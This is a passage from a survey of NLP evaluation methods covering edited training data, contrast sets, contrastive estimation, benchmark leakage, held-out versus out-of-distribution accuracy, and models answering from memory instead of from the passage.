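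One likely reason is that edited examples repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the label. On this test, the model trained on edited data did worse than both of the others, including the one trained only on the originals that the edited set also contained.

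In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He explain such failures with a linear model. The label is 1 or −1, and each feature is a number that tends to be higher for one label than for the other. This relation holds in new data for robust features but not for spurious ones. A model fitted to ordinary training data can't distinguish the two kinds, so it uses both. An ideal edit moves every robust feature to its typical value for the opposite label and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so that the model learns to ignore them.

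Real editors may change only some of the robust features. If they turn every entailment into a contradiction by changing the verb, numbers, places and all other features stay the same across both labels. The unchanged robust features then look exactly like spurious ones, so the model ignores them too.

Let *p* be the share of the robust signal that lies in the features the editors change. Assume unlimited data, noise with a variance of 1, and robust and spurious features that are equally informative in training, with a signal strength of 1 each. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model on new data. Solving the equations gives

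error after ordinary training = 1/6

error after training on edits = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Edits that cover all the robust features (p = 1) remove the error. Edits that cover a quarter of the signal raise it to 0.3, almost twice the error without any edits. At p = 1/2, the error is the same with or without edits. Joshi and He give a higher break-even threshold of about 0.77, but their equations as printed do not seem to support it. Under either threshold, edits that cover too little of the signal can increase the error.

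They looked for the same effect in real data. For BoolQ, they trained RoBERTa on 9,427 questions, replacing 683 of them with crowdworkers' edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of several types. The table shows accuracy.

| Type of edit in the test | No edits in training | Replaced words in training | Negation edits in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | 65.8 | 77.4 | 63.2 |
| Negation | 62.6 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
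| Replaced phrase | 69.0 | 80.8 | 66.7 |
| Number or quantity | 61.0 | 70.8 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 57.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |

Training on negation edits raised accuracy most on other negation edits and slightly lowered it on replaced words and phrases. Training on replaced words, a much broader category, raised accuracy on every type of edit. On SNLI, training on a narrow type of edit lowered accuracy more. A model trained on inserted words got 55.0% of the negation edits right, compared with 69.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs.

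Edits can also strengthen an artifact. In the edited SNLI data, "no" and "not" predicted contradiction even more reliably than in the original. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after ordinary training.

Stronger models may gain less from training on edited data. On MultiNLI as a whole, this training changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. More varied edits helped, even with the same amount of data. Edits also need not be minimal, since *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser machine-written edits made better training data for sentiment.

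*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) provides the evidence closest to contrast sets for reading comprehension. Crowdworkers changed up to four words in BoolQ questions to reverse the answer, expanding 4,000 original questions into a collection of 17,000. Khashabi et al. trained RoBERTa on samples from this collection and tested it on the experts' 339 edited BoolQ questions, 260 yes/no questions from another dataset, MultiRC, and the original BoolQ test set. The crowdworkers and the experts were different people, so the first test shows whether training on one group's edits carries over to another's.

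With the same number of training questions, replacing some new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three tests. Edits helped when they cost less than new questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edit and put the price of a new question at about $0.60. With a budget that buys 1,500 new questions, spending part of the money on edits raised accuracy by about 10% on the experts' edits and 5% on MultiRC. At those prices, the same budget buys about 750 new questions with three edits each, or 3,000 questions in all, which means much of the benefit came from having twice as much data.

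Edits may not usually be cheaper than new examples. Joshi and He cite work by Samuel Bowman and three co-authors, who found that the two cost about the same. Joshi and He also found that adding more of the BoolQ edits lowered scores on MultiRC, perhaps because the model overfitted to a few kinds of edit. A high score after training on edits is therefore most informative when different people wrote the training edits and the test.

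### Training on whole sets

Ordinary training treats each question separately, so a model may see an original question and its edited version thousands of steps apart. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) trained models on closely related questions together, using an objective called contrastive estimation.

Let ψ(q, a) be the probability that a model gives to answer *a* for question *q*. Ordinary training raises log ψ(q, a) for each correct pair, which compares the right answer with all other possible answers to the same question. The most successful version of contrastive estimation compares questions instead. It raises

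log [ ψ(q, a) / Σ ψ(q′, a) ],

where the sum runs over all the questions q′ in the set, including q.

In the lifeboat passage, "Which ship did the lifeboat reach first?" and the same question with "last" form such a set. Suppose a model ignores the changed word and gives *Alma* a probability of 0.9 for both questions. It does well on the first question by the ordinary measure, but its contrastive fraction is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5. Raising both probabilities equally doesn't change the fraction. To improve it, the model has to use the changed word to make *Alma* less probable for "last" than for "first".

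Contrastive estimation worked badly alone, because it gives no guidance about answers outside the set. Dua and colleagues therefore added it to the ordinary objective, and continued training a T5 model that they had already fine-tuned in the usual way. ROPES contains many nearly identical questions with different answers, which they paired up automatically. These are the results on its development set:

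| Training objective | Exact match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on the set's wrong answers | 68.3 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary and contrastive, comparing answers | 74.5 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary and contrastive, comparing questions | 76.6 | 64.7 |

More steps of ordinary training brought no improvement, so the gain came from the new objective. But this consistency score covers pairs from ROPES itself, not the experts' 2020 contrast set. On the official ROPES test, whose questions come from different authors and have a different mix of answers, exact match rose only from 56.7 to 60.5. Much of the model's gain was limited to questions like those it had trained on.

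Consistency also rose no more than expected from the gain in accuracy. If errors were independent, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% would raise consistency by about 15 points, from 43% to 59%. It actually rose 12.6 points. By the equation for pairs, the share with both answers wrong fell from about 21% to 12%, while the share with exactly one right fell only from 27% to 24%. The new objective thus mainly corrected pairs in which the model had both answers wrong, and did less for those in which it may have ignored the difference between the questions. Johnson and Marasović calculate a relative consistency of 100% before and after.

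On HotpotQA's comparison questions, the effect on consistency was much larger. A program created the contrast sets by changing words such as "more" to "less". Adding the program's questions to the training data raised consistency from 51.2% to 76.7%, and contrastive estimation raised it further, to 87.3%. Here the same rules produced the edits for training and testing.

Contrastive estimation depends on having suitable sets. Quoref has few natural pairs, so Dua and colleagues used a model's own alternative answers, most of which were garbled versions of its first choice. The score rose only from 84.8 to 85.0. Johnson and Marasović tried the method on CondaQA, where each passage comes with edited versions. For pairs with a scope or affirmative edit, consistency changed by −2.6 to +3.1 points.

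### Leakage

A model can also score well because the test was in its training data. Gardner and colleagues published their contrast sets in 2020, so the web pages used to train later language models may include the questions and answers. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that checks for this, but there is some evidence on the datasets the contrast sets came from.

*HRM-Text* (2026) checked whether DROP test questions shared sequences of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) with the training data of its language models. For the larger model, which has a billion parameters, this overlap had a small but statistically significant effect on the DROP score. The effect was no longer significant with sequences of 20 tokens, and the model still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap. Memorised questions can therefore explain little of its performance.

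*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares 12 benchmarks with samples from four large training collections. BoolQ was one of three benchmarks with noticeable overlap, and it overlapped most with a collection of educational web pages. The matches were in the passages, not the answers. This is unsurprising because the passages come from Wikipedia, and the overlap doesn't reveal the answers to the experts' new questions about them.

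*Gaperon* (2025) reports that adding complete benchmark test sets late in the training of a French and English model family had a substantial effect on final scores. Accidental leaks of test questions may matter less. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, scored 4.3 points higher on questions from HellaSwag, a text-completion test, when the questions had exact matches in its training data.

If part of a contrast set has leaked into a model's training data, the effect on its score depends on which part. DROP and BoolQ are older and more widely used than their contrast sets, so a model is more likely to have seen the pivots than the edits. If it remembers the answer to a pivot and repeats it after the edit, its consistency will be too low as a measure of how well it reads. If it has also seen the edits and their answers, its consistency will be too high. o3-mini passed only 53.5% of the DROP contrast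 sets, so it cannot have memorised them all.

A developer who suspects a leak could have experts write new edits for the same pivots. If people find the old and new edits equally hard but the model does much worse on the new ones, the old ones were probably in its training data.

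## Contrast sets and held-out accuracy compared as evidence of generalisation

Researchers cite both held-out accuracy and contrast consistency as evidence that a model generalises, but the two scores support different claims. Held-out accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on new examples from the same source as its training data. Contrast consistency shows whether a model stays right when an expert edits an example in a way that matters to the answer.

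### What each score estimates

A held-out test set is a random sample of its source, so a model's score on it differs from the model's accuracy on the whole source only by chance, and the size of that error is known. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, collected 7,938 new questions on Wikipedia articles using SQuAD's procedure. The 95% confidence interval for a model's F1 score on these questions was ±0.6 points on average.

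They also divide the difference between a model's scores on an old test S and a new test S′ into three parts. If D and D′ are the sources of the two tests, and A is the model's score, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap. Developers who try many versions of a model on one test tend to pick a version that happens to suit that test, which makes the score too high. The second term is the real difference between the sources, and the third is the sampling error of the new test.

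This equation can't explain the gap between a held-out score and a contrast score, because a contrast set has no source D′ to draw more examples from. The experts chose pivots that allowed an edit, then chose the edits. A contrast score has a margin of error, such as the 11 to 12 points for consistency on BoolQ, but this margin covers only how much the score might change if the same editors wrote more sets of the same kind, not how often users would ask such questions.

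### Three senses of generalisation

A model can generalise to new examples from the same source, to new sources, or to every example covered by the rule that the task intends. BoolQ has a test for each:

| Generalisation to | Kind of test | Test for a model trained on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| The same source | Held-out test | More questions that people typed into Google |
| New sources | Data that other people collected from other texts | Yes/no questions from MultiRC |
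| The intended rule | Contrast set | The experts' 339 edited questions |

Khashabi and colleagues ran all three tests on their models, but used "generalization" only for the MultiRC scores and called the contrast scores "robustness". Readers therefore have to check how each paper uses the word "generalization". A test can provide evidence only that a model has not learned the intended rule.

Contrast sets also differ from tests on new sources in what they compare. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the two kinds of test contrastive and shifted evaluations. A contrastive evaluation compares a model's answers to matched versions of one input, whereas a shifted evaluation compares average scores on two collections. If a model loses five points on a new source, it may be slightly worse at everything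 or fail completely on one kind of passage, and the average doesn't show which. Matched versions can show which change the model failed to handle.

### Two models with equal held-out accuracy

Suppose every question in a dataset asks which of two events came first, and 90% of the passages mention the earlier event first. Model A always picks the event mentioned first. Model B compares the dates but misreads them in a random 10% of questions. An editor then swaps the dates in each test passage, which reverses the correct answer.

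| Score (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy on the edited passages | 10 | 90 |
| Contrast consistency | 0 | 81 |
| Accuracy on a source with 95% of passages in order | 95 | 90 |
| Accuracy on a source with 60% of passages in order | 60 | 90 |

Model A gives the same answer before and after each edit, so it gets exactly one question right in every pair. Model B gets both right in 81% of pairs (0.9²).

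If a user only has more passages from the original source, the two models are equally useful, and the cheaper one will do. If Model A had a held-out accuracy of 92%, it would be the better choice here, even with a consistency of zero. It would also be better for chronicles, which nearly always tell events in order. Model B is better for news reports that begin with the latest event. It is also safer when nobody knows what the passages will be like, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the order in which a passage tells events. Only Model B could support a claim that a model can put events in order.

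The distribution of errors may also matter. Model A is wrong on every passage that departs from chronological order, so it would be useless to a historian interested in exactly those passages. Model B's errors are spread over all kinds of passage.

The example also shows how little held-out accuracy restricts consistency. With one edit per pivot, a model that gets 90% of the pivots right can have any consistency from 0% to 90%. Johnson and Marasović count the pivots and the edits together, so by their definition Model A has an accuracy of 50% and Model B 90%. Consistency can vary much less when this combined accuracy is fixed, which is why they consider a gain in consistency of five percentage points substantial at the same accuracy.

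### Whether held-out accuracy predicts scores on new sources

Real models rarely rely on a single shortcut as completely as Model A, so we need experiments to find out how far held-out accuracy carries over to new sources. Miller and colleagues tested over 100 models from the public SQuAD ranking on their new Wikipedia questions and on questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The slope in the table is the gain in F1 on the new test for each extra point on SQuAD. R² is the share of the variation between models that a straight line accounts for.

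| New test | Models' average fall in F1 | Slope | R² | People's fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 3.0 |

The small fall on Wikipedia means that years of competition on the same test had hardly inflated the SQuAD scores. On the other sources, held-out F1 predicted the models' ranking well, but not their scores. BERT scored 92.7 on SQuAD but only 80.8 on product reviews. People's scores fell by only three points on the same reviews, so the questions can't have been much harder to answer.

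The straight-line fit is close partly because the models varied so much in quality. Among the best models, the ranking was less reliable. XLNet came first on SQuAD and fifth on the Amazon questions, where it scored 81.7. A variant called XLNet-123 scored slightly lower on SQuAD but reached 85.7 on Amazon.

These tests changed the texts but kept SQuAD's instructions, interface and type of worker, so the falls can be attributed to the texts. But any annotation artifact that came from the instructions probably exists in the new questions too, and relying on it would not lower a model's score.

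In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) covered a wider range of collection methods by testing over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including DROP, HotpotQA and a set of medical questions. For the models trained on SQuAD, which were the majority, F1 on SQuAD again predicted average F1 on the other datasets. Neither the type of network nor two training methods designed to make models more robust changed this relation.

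The relation broke down for models that had little or no training on SQuAD. Models prompted with an instruction alone, or with a few sample questions as well, did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Fine-tuning GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 raised their SQuAD scores but reduced this advantage. The best fine-tuned model was more than ten points ahead of the best prompted model on SQuAD but about level with it elsewhere, so a large part of its lead came from learning things that were useful only on SQuAD.

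The relation also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with search results as passages, higher SQuAD scores brought smaller gains than on most other datasets. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they had passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD.

Held-out accuracy predicts how similarly trained models will rank on many new sources. This is useful for choosing a model, but it is weak evidence about whether a model has learned the intended rule. If two models both use a shortcut that works on most sources, the more accurate one may still score higher on every source.

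### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Held-out accuracy is no help in choosing between models that score the same, and D'Amour and colleagues show that such models can differ a good deal. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.4 a day both with β = 0.5 and D = 10 days and with β = 0.6 and D = 5 days, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But if nothing slows the epidemic, the first predicts that 48% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second 30%.

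To see whether language models behave similarly, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the inference dataset MultiNLI, changing only the random starting point. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the dataset's standard tests. Their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests, each of which contains a particular kind of difficult example. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' standard scores and their scores on several of these tests. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

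| Stress test | Rank correlation with the standard test |
|---|---|
| HANS, where shared words are misleading | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 0.05 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.18 |
| An irrelevant negation added | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 0.40 |

Only one point separates the best and worst models on the standard test, so their order is partly due to chance, which lowers every correlation. Still, a developer who picked the model with the highest standard score would have learned almost nothing about its score on HANS. Most of the stress tests were also weakly correlated with one another, so a model that did well on a test of one shortcut did not reliably do well on a test of another.

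Awadalla and colleagues found less variation when they fine-tuned RoBERTa several times on SQuAD. The resulting models had similar average scores on the other datasets. The task and model were different, but the type of test may also explain the lower variation, because a stress test concentrates on examples where one shortcut fails, while an average over 15 ordinary datasets includes many examples where it works.

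As with stress tests, one trained model's consistency on contrast sets may be a poor guide to the consistency of another copy trained from a different random start. Researchers comparing two designs, such as BERT and RoBERTa, should therefore train several copies of each and score them all.

The result on a new source may not carry over to another new source either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. At many points during training, they scored each model on the held-out test and on seven other datasets. They then calculated how far each score on another dataset was above or below what the held-out score would predict,

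e = (score on the other dataset) − (score predicted from held-out accuracy),

and correlated these differences between pairs of datasets. If models acquired a single general ability to cope with new data, the correlations should nearly all be positive. Some were positive and others negative, and the same pair of datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another.

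The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, correctly classified 96.1% of the held-out examples and 86.0% of the MultiNLI examples. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers need several new test sets before they can say that a model generalises. They did not include contrast sets, but their result casts doubt on whether one contrast score could replace tests on new sources.

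### One study with both kinds of test

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues used both new sources and contrast sets. They surveyed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 to find which datasets researchers commonly train on and which they use to test robustness, and arrived at 101 combinations of training and test data. They fine-tuned 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and averaged the results over three random starts.

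In 14 of the combinations, all of which used a test from a new source, at least one model scored over 90% on the held-out test and lost no more than three points on the new source. In most of these 14, even a small model did so. Gupta and colleagues advise against further robustness research on them because strong models no longer have trouble with them. Sentiment analysis and language inference had the fewest unsolved combinations. In reading comprehension, no model both scored above 90% and kept its score on a new source.

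They also looked at tests designed to be difficult, including two of the experts' contrast sets, and considered only models that scored at least 85 on the held-out test. For some of these tests, the table shows the best result and how far it was below the same model's held-out score.

| Test | Best score | Points below held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, experts' contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| BoolQ, crowdworkers' edits | 78.1 | 11.1 |
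| MultiRC | 71.8 | 14.3 |
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| IMDb, experts' edited reviews | 95.7 | 0.3 |

On BoolQ, the model with the best contrast score got 89.2% on the held-out test and 79.3% on the contrast set, so its error rate was almost twice as high on the contrast set. If both contrast scores cover only the edited questions, the gap between held-out and contrast accuracy has narrowed from 15.0 points for RoBERTa in 2020 to 9.9. Some of this narrowing may be luck, because 79.3% is the best of many results on a few hundred questions and has a margin of error of at least four points.

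Contrast sets, like other tests, can become too easy. In 2020, BERT's accuracy was nearly ten points lower on the edited IMDb film reviews than on the originals, but by 2023 the best model's accuracy was almost the same on both.

Scores fell further on MultiRC and NewsQA than on the BoolQ contrast set, but a larger fall does not make a new source a stricter test. NewsQA differs from SQuAD in its texts, its questions and how its creators collected answers. Miller and colleagues note that people's F1 also differs by ten points between the two datasets. In a contrast set, the edited question shares nearly everything with its pivot, so a fall in score has fewer possible explanations.

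To measure contrast consistency, Gupta and colleagues used a single model, Flan-T5-11B, instead of fine-tuning all 19 models on every dataset. Its developers had already trained it on many tasks, including every dataset in the comparison except CondaQA. Each test question came with an instruction and eight sample questions. The model was more accurate than the 2020 models on almost all the datasets. Consistency was also considerably higher on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but there was no matching gain on BoolQ or DROP. It was high only on IMDb. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not improve its consistency on any dataset. Taking the most common of several reasoned answers helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES.

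BoolQ and DROP are the clearest cases here of accuracy rising without a similar rise in consistency, but neither is conclusive. BoolQ has only 70 contrast sets, so the test could easily miss a gain of five or even ten points. DROP has 623, and the margin of error on a consistency of 39% is only about four points, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the 2020 model, MTMSN, had special components for arithmetic, while Flan-T5 had to write out the answer itself. Flan-T5 may be better than MTMSN at reading comprehension but still weak at subtraction.

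Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers should put part of their effort into contrast sets for popular benchmarks such as MMLU, instead of producing more tests of the usual kind. Their study left out proprietary models and any with hundreds of billions of parameters, so its scores don't show what the strongest models could do, even in 2023.

### Contrast scores across many models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) comes closest to directly comparing the two scores across many models. It plots each model's accuracy on BoolQ and IMDb against its consistency on the experts' contrast sets. For BoolQ, it includes only edits that change the answer.

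Every model scored much lower on the BoolQ contrast sets than on the ordinary questions. Several had moderate accuracy but almost no consistency. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J got 55% of the ordinary questions right but only 3.6% of the contrast sets. This gap doesn't point to a subtle shortcut, because always answering "yes" would get 62% of the ordinary questions right, which is more than GPT-J managed.

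The film reviews are more informative because many models did well on them. GLM, with 130 billion parameters, had the highest held-out accuracy, at 95.6%. Its accuracy fell to 86.9% on the contrast sets, which was one of the largest drops. Small edits that didn't change the sentiment, such as typing errors, lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points. A developer who relied on held-out accuracy and label-preserving edits would have missed most of the problem.

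The comparison does not include a correlation coefficient, and a high one would be hard to interpret. If errors were random, models with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% would have pairwise consistencies of about 36%, 56% and 81%. Accuracy and consistency would then be almost perfectly correlated even if the contrast sets added no information.

Studies of other kinds of consistency are no substitute for studies of contrast sets. In *SCORE* (2025), models with higher average accuracy also tended to be more consistent, but the test did not use contrast sets. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, including reading questions from school exams. Across 34 models, scores fell on the paraphrases but the ranking changed little. Six of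 the models had nearly identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option. A model that did so would be perfectly consistent under paraphrase.

To show that contrast sets help predict performance on new sources, a study would have to compare models with similar held-out accuracy and check whether the more consistent ones do better on those sources. A short search found no such study, and none that correlates contrast scores with held-out accuracy across many models. The method of Boglioni and colleagues could be used for this. A researcher could fine-tune many models on BoolQ, measure how far each model's contrast score and new-source score are above or below what its held-out accuracy predicts, and correlate the two differences. With 19 models, the correlation would have to be at least 0.47 to be distinguishable from chance, and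 with 100 models about 0.2. If the correlation were near zero, contrast sets could still show that a model breaks the intended rule, but they would be little help in choosing a model for new texts.

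## Models that can answer from memory

A large language model learns from a huge and varied collection of text, not from one dataset. To test its reading comprehension, researchers usually just give it a passage and a question, sometimes after a few sample questions. Its accuracy on the BoolQ test still estimates how well it would answer more BoolQ questions. But the test questions are no longer new examples from the model's training source, because the model had no single source and its training data may have included some of the test.

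A model that was never fine-tuned on DROP had less opportunity to learn that "2" is the most common answer to DROP's "How many" questions, but it may still score well by answering from memory instead of using the passage. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a large comparison from 2022, includes a version of Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) that omits the passages. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 still scored 38.9% on it.

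### Separating reading from recall

In the DROP passage about King Charles, he sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in 1518. A model might say that he went to Castile first because it compared the dates, because Castile comes first in the text, or because it learned about the king's travels in training. Edits to the passage can separate these three explanations:

| Version of the passage | Compares the dates (correct) | Goes by order of mention | Answers from memory |
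|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Castile | Castile | Castile |
| Dates swapped | Barcelona | Castile | Castile |
| Order of mention swapped | Castile | Barcelona | Castile |
| Both swapped | Barcelona | Barcelona | Castile |

A model that fails only after the dates are swapped may have a misplaced decision boundary, so that it can't use dates to put events in order. Or it may be able to order events by date but give more weight to memorized information than to the text. The last two rows distinguish these explanations, because a model that answers from memory outputs "Castile" every time.

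Invented passages are another check, because a model can't answer questions about them from memory. If a model puts the rescues by the fictional Penmarrow lifeboat in the right order but fails on the passage about King Charles, memory is the more likely cause of the failure. A researcher can also ask the question without any passage to see whether the model already knows the answer.

Answering from memory hurts a model on some of the experts' contrast sets and helps it on others. Many edits in DROP and ROPES make the passage false, for example by having gibberellins stop a plant from growing, so a model that relies on memory will fail them. In BoolQ, the editors changed only the questions, and the answers remain true in the real world. A model that has memorized when the White House was built can answer that George Washington never lived there without using the paragraph. Passing a BoolQ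 set is therefore weaker evidence of reading for current models than for those of 2020, which had memorized less.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used a program to create passages that contradict what a model has learned. In one example, the passage states that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the question is whom it fought in World War I. The program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan", but the model still answers "Germany".

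The procedure works for questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The program replaces every mention of the answer with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. Longpre and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and counted how often it now gave the original answer (p_o) or the substitute (p_s). They define the memorisation ratio as

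M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

T5, a model that writes its answers freely, was tested after fine-tuning on Natural Questions. It was then trained again with some edited passages added to the training data. The last two columns show exact match on unedited passages.

| Questions (all figures in %) | M, ordinary training | M, edited passages added | Exact match, ordinary training | Exact match, edited passages added |
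|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New questions, answers not seen | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA (questions on news articles) | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

T5 relied on memory mainly when the answer had appeared in its fine-tuning data. The ratio also grew with model size. On the first two groups of questions, it rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

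This is partly because a search program had chosen the training passages and some did not contain the answer, so the model could do better in training by memorising answers. When Longpre and colleagues used less relevant passages, the ratio rose. Adding edited passages made memorised answers wrong more often, and the ratio fell almost to zero. The model also improved on unedited passages for questions outside its training set, which suggests that relying on memory had been hurting it there too.

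However, most failures did not come from memory. The model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. If that figure is for the training questions, a ratio of 29.5% implies that the model gave the substitute about 48% of the time and a third answer about 32% of the time. In a sample of 40 third answers, about half appeared nowhere in the passage, and a quarter were arguably right, for example because they reworded the substitute. A RoBERTa model that could only copy from the passage almost never gave the original answer, but it still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

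Some edited passages were also faulty. When people marked the answer in the text, their choice matched the gold answer for 91% of the original passages and 82% of the edited ones.

Researchers still use the edited passages, now known as NQ-Swap. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models' average F1 was 76.0 on the original passages and 56.9 on the edited ones. If faulty edits lowered the models' scores by the same proportion as they lowered people's scores in 2021, those edits account for seven or eight points of the 19-point drop.

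Telling the models to answer only from the passage raised F1 on edited passages to just 60.3. A stronger remedy is contrastive decoding, which compares the probability of each next word with and without the passage and favours words that the passage makes more likely. Its best-known form raised F1 on edited passages to 62.4 but lowered it on the original passages to 72.5, because it also changed correct answers.

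Lee and colleagues therefore keep a model's first answer if it occurs in the passage, and use contrastive decoding only if it does not. This raised the scores to 65.2 on the edited passages and 78.2 on the originals. This check would help less with most contrast sets. After the dates in the King Charles passage are swapped, the wrong answer, "Castile", still occurs in the text, so it passes the check. The check also accepts every "yes" or "no" answer.

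### When the passage is wrong

In a reading-comprehension test, the gold answer follows the passage even if the passage is false, but following a false passage outside a test can be a mistake. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The experiment used 86 questions from a set of 150 difficult multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health. The 86 were suitable for the experiment, and every model answered each of them correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. A language model then expanded a plausible wrong answer to each question into a convincing document. The tested models received the document with the question and had to justify their answer briefly.

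The models usually gave the document's wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory more often than the other models. Only about a third of all responses, including those to two older collections of false passages, mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user.

The models mostly rejected the passages from FaithEval, one of the older collections, whose claims are more obviously false. Lee and colleagues also used FaithEval but counted the passage's answer as correct, and their six smaller models gave that answer 63.6% of the time. A model that kept to its own knowledge would do well if rejecting false passages counted as correct, but badly under Lee and colleagues' scoring. A test therefore has to make clear whether the model should answer from the passage or say what is true.

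In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues had the models use the false documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that pointed out a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter.

Plausibility may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts the swapped-name experiment with a 2024 experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A model may reject "Taiwan" because the sentence is absurd, yet accept a believable change of date. Its score on swapped names would then poorly predict its score on a contrast set written by experts.

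*Task Matters* (2025) reports that a passage contradicting a model's knowledge lowers performance only slightly on tasks that need hardly any knowledge, but a lot on tasks that depend on it. It also warns that language models used to grade answers may be biased by their own knowledge. Such a grader might mark "Taiwan" wrong even though it is the gold answer.

### Edited questions without a passage

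In open-domain question answering, a system receives only a question and has to find the relevant passages itself. Editors have no supplied passage to change to match an edited question, so the question needs an answer that is true in the real world.

In *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 3,343 questions, each a minimally edited version of one from the Natural Questions training set. For example, "When did Australia stop using one cent coins?" (answer: 1992) became "When did Australia start using one cent coins?" (answer: 1966).

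They collected the questions in four steps:

1. **Find candidates.** The language model InstructGPT wrote ten variants of each question. Others came from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had rewritten ambiguous questions more precisely.
2. **Keep the edits small.** A program allowed changes of at most three words and required the two questions to be very similar in meaning, though not paraphrases.
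3. **Remove likely failures.** It rejected variants that only added a word such as "first" or "not", because InstructGPT often produced unanswerable questions this way.
4. **Check the answers.** For InstructGPT's questions, the researchers accepted its answer if Google displayed the same one in a highlighted box. Otherwise, a crowdworker looked up the answer. If it differed from InstructGPT's, a second worker did the same, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed.

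In the tested system, a retriever called DPR represents questions and passages as lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's. A second model, the reader, then writes an answer based on the top 20 passages. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Ordinary test questions | Edited, from AmbigQA | Edited, from InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
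| Answer occurs in the 20 passages (%) | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Exact match (%) | 49.1 | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Exact match relative to answers retrieved (%) | 60 | 33 | 40 |

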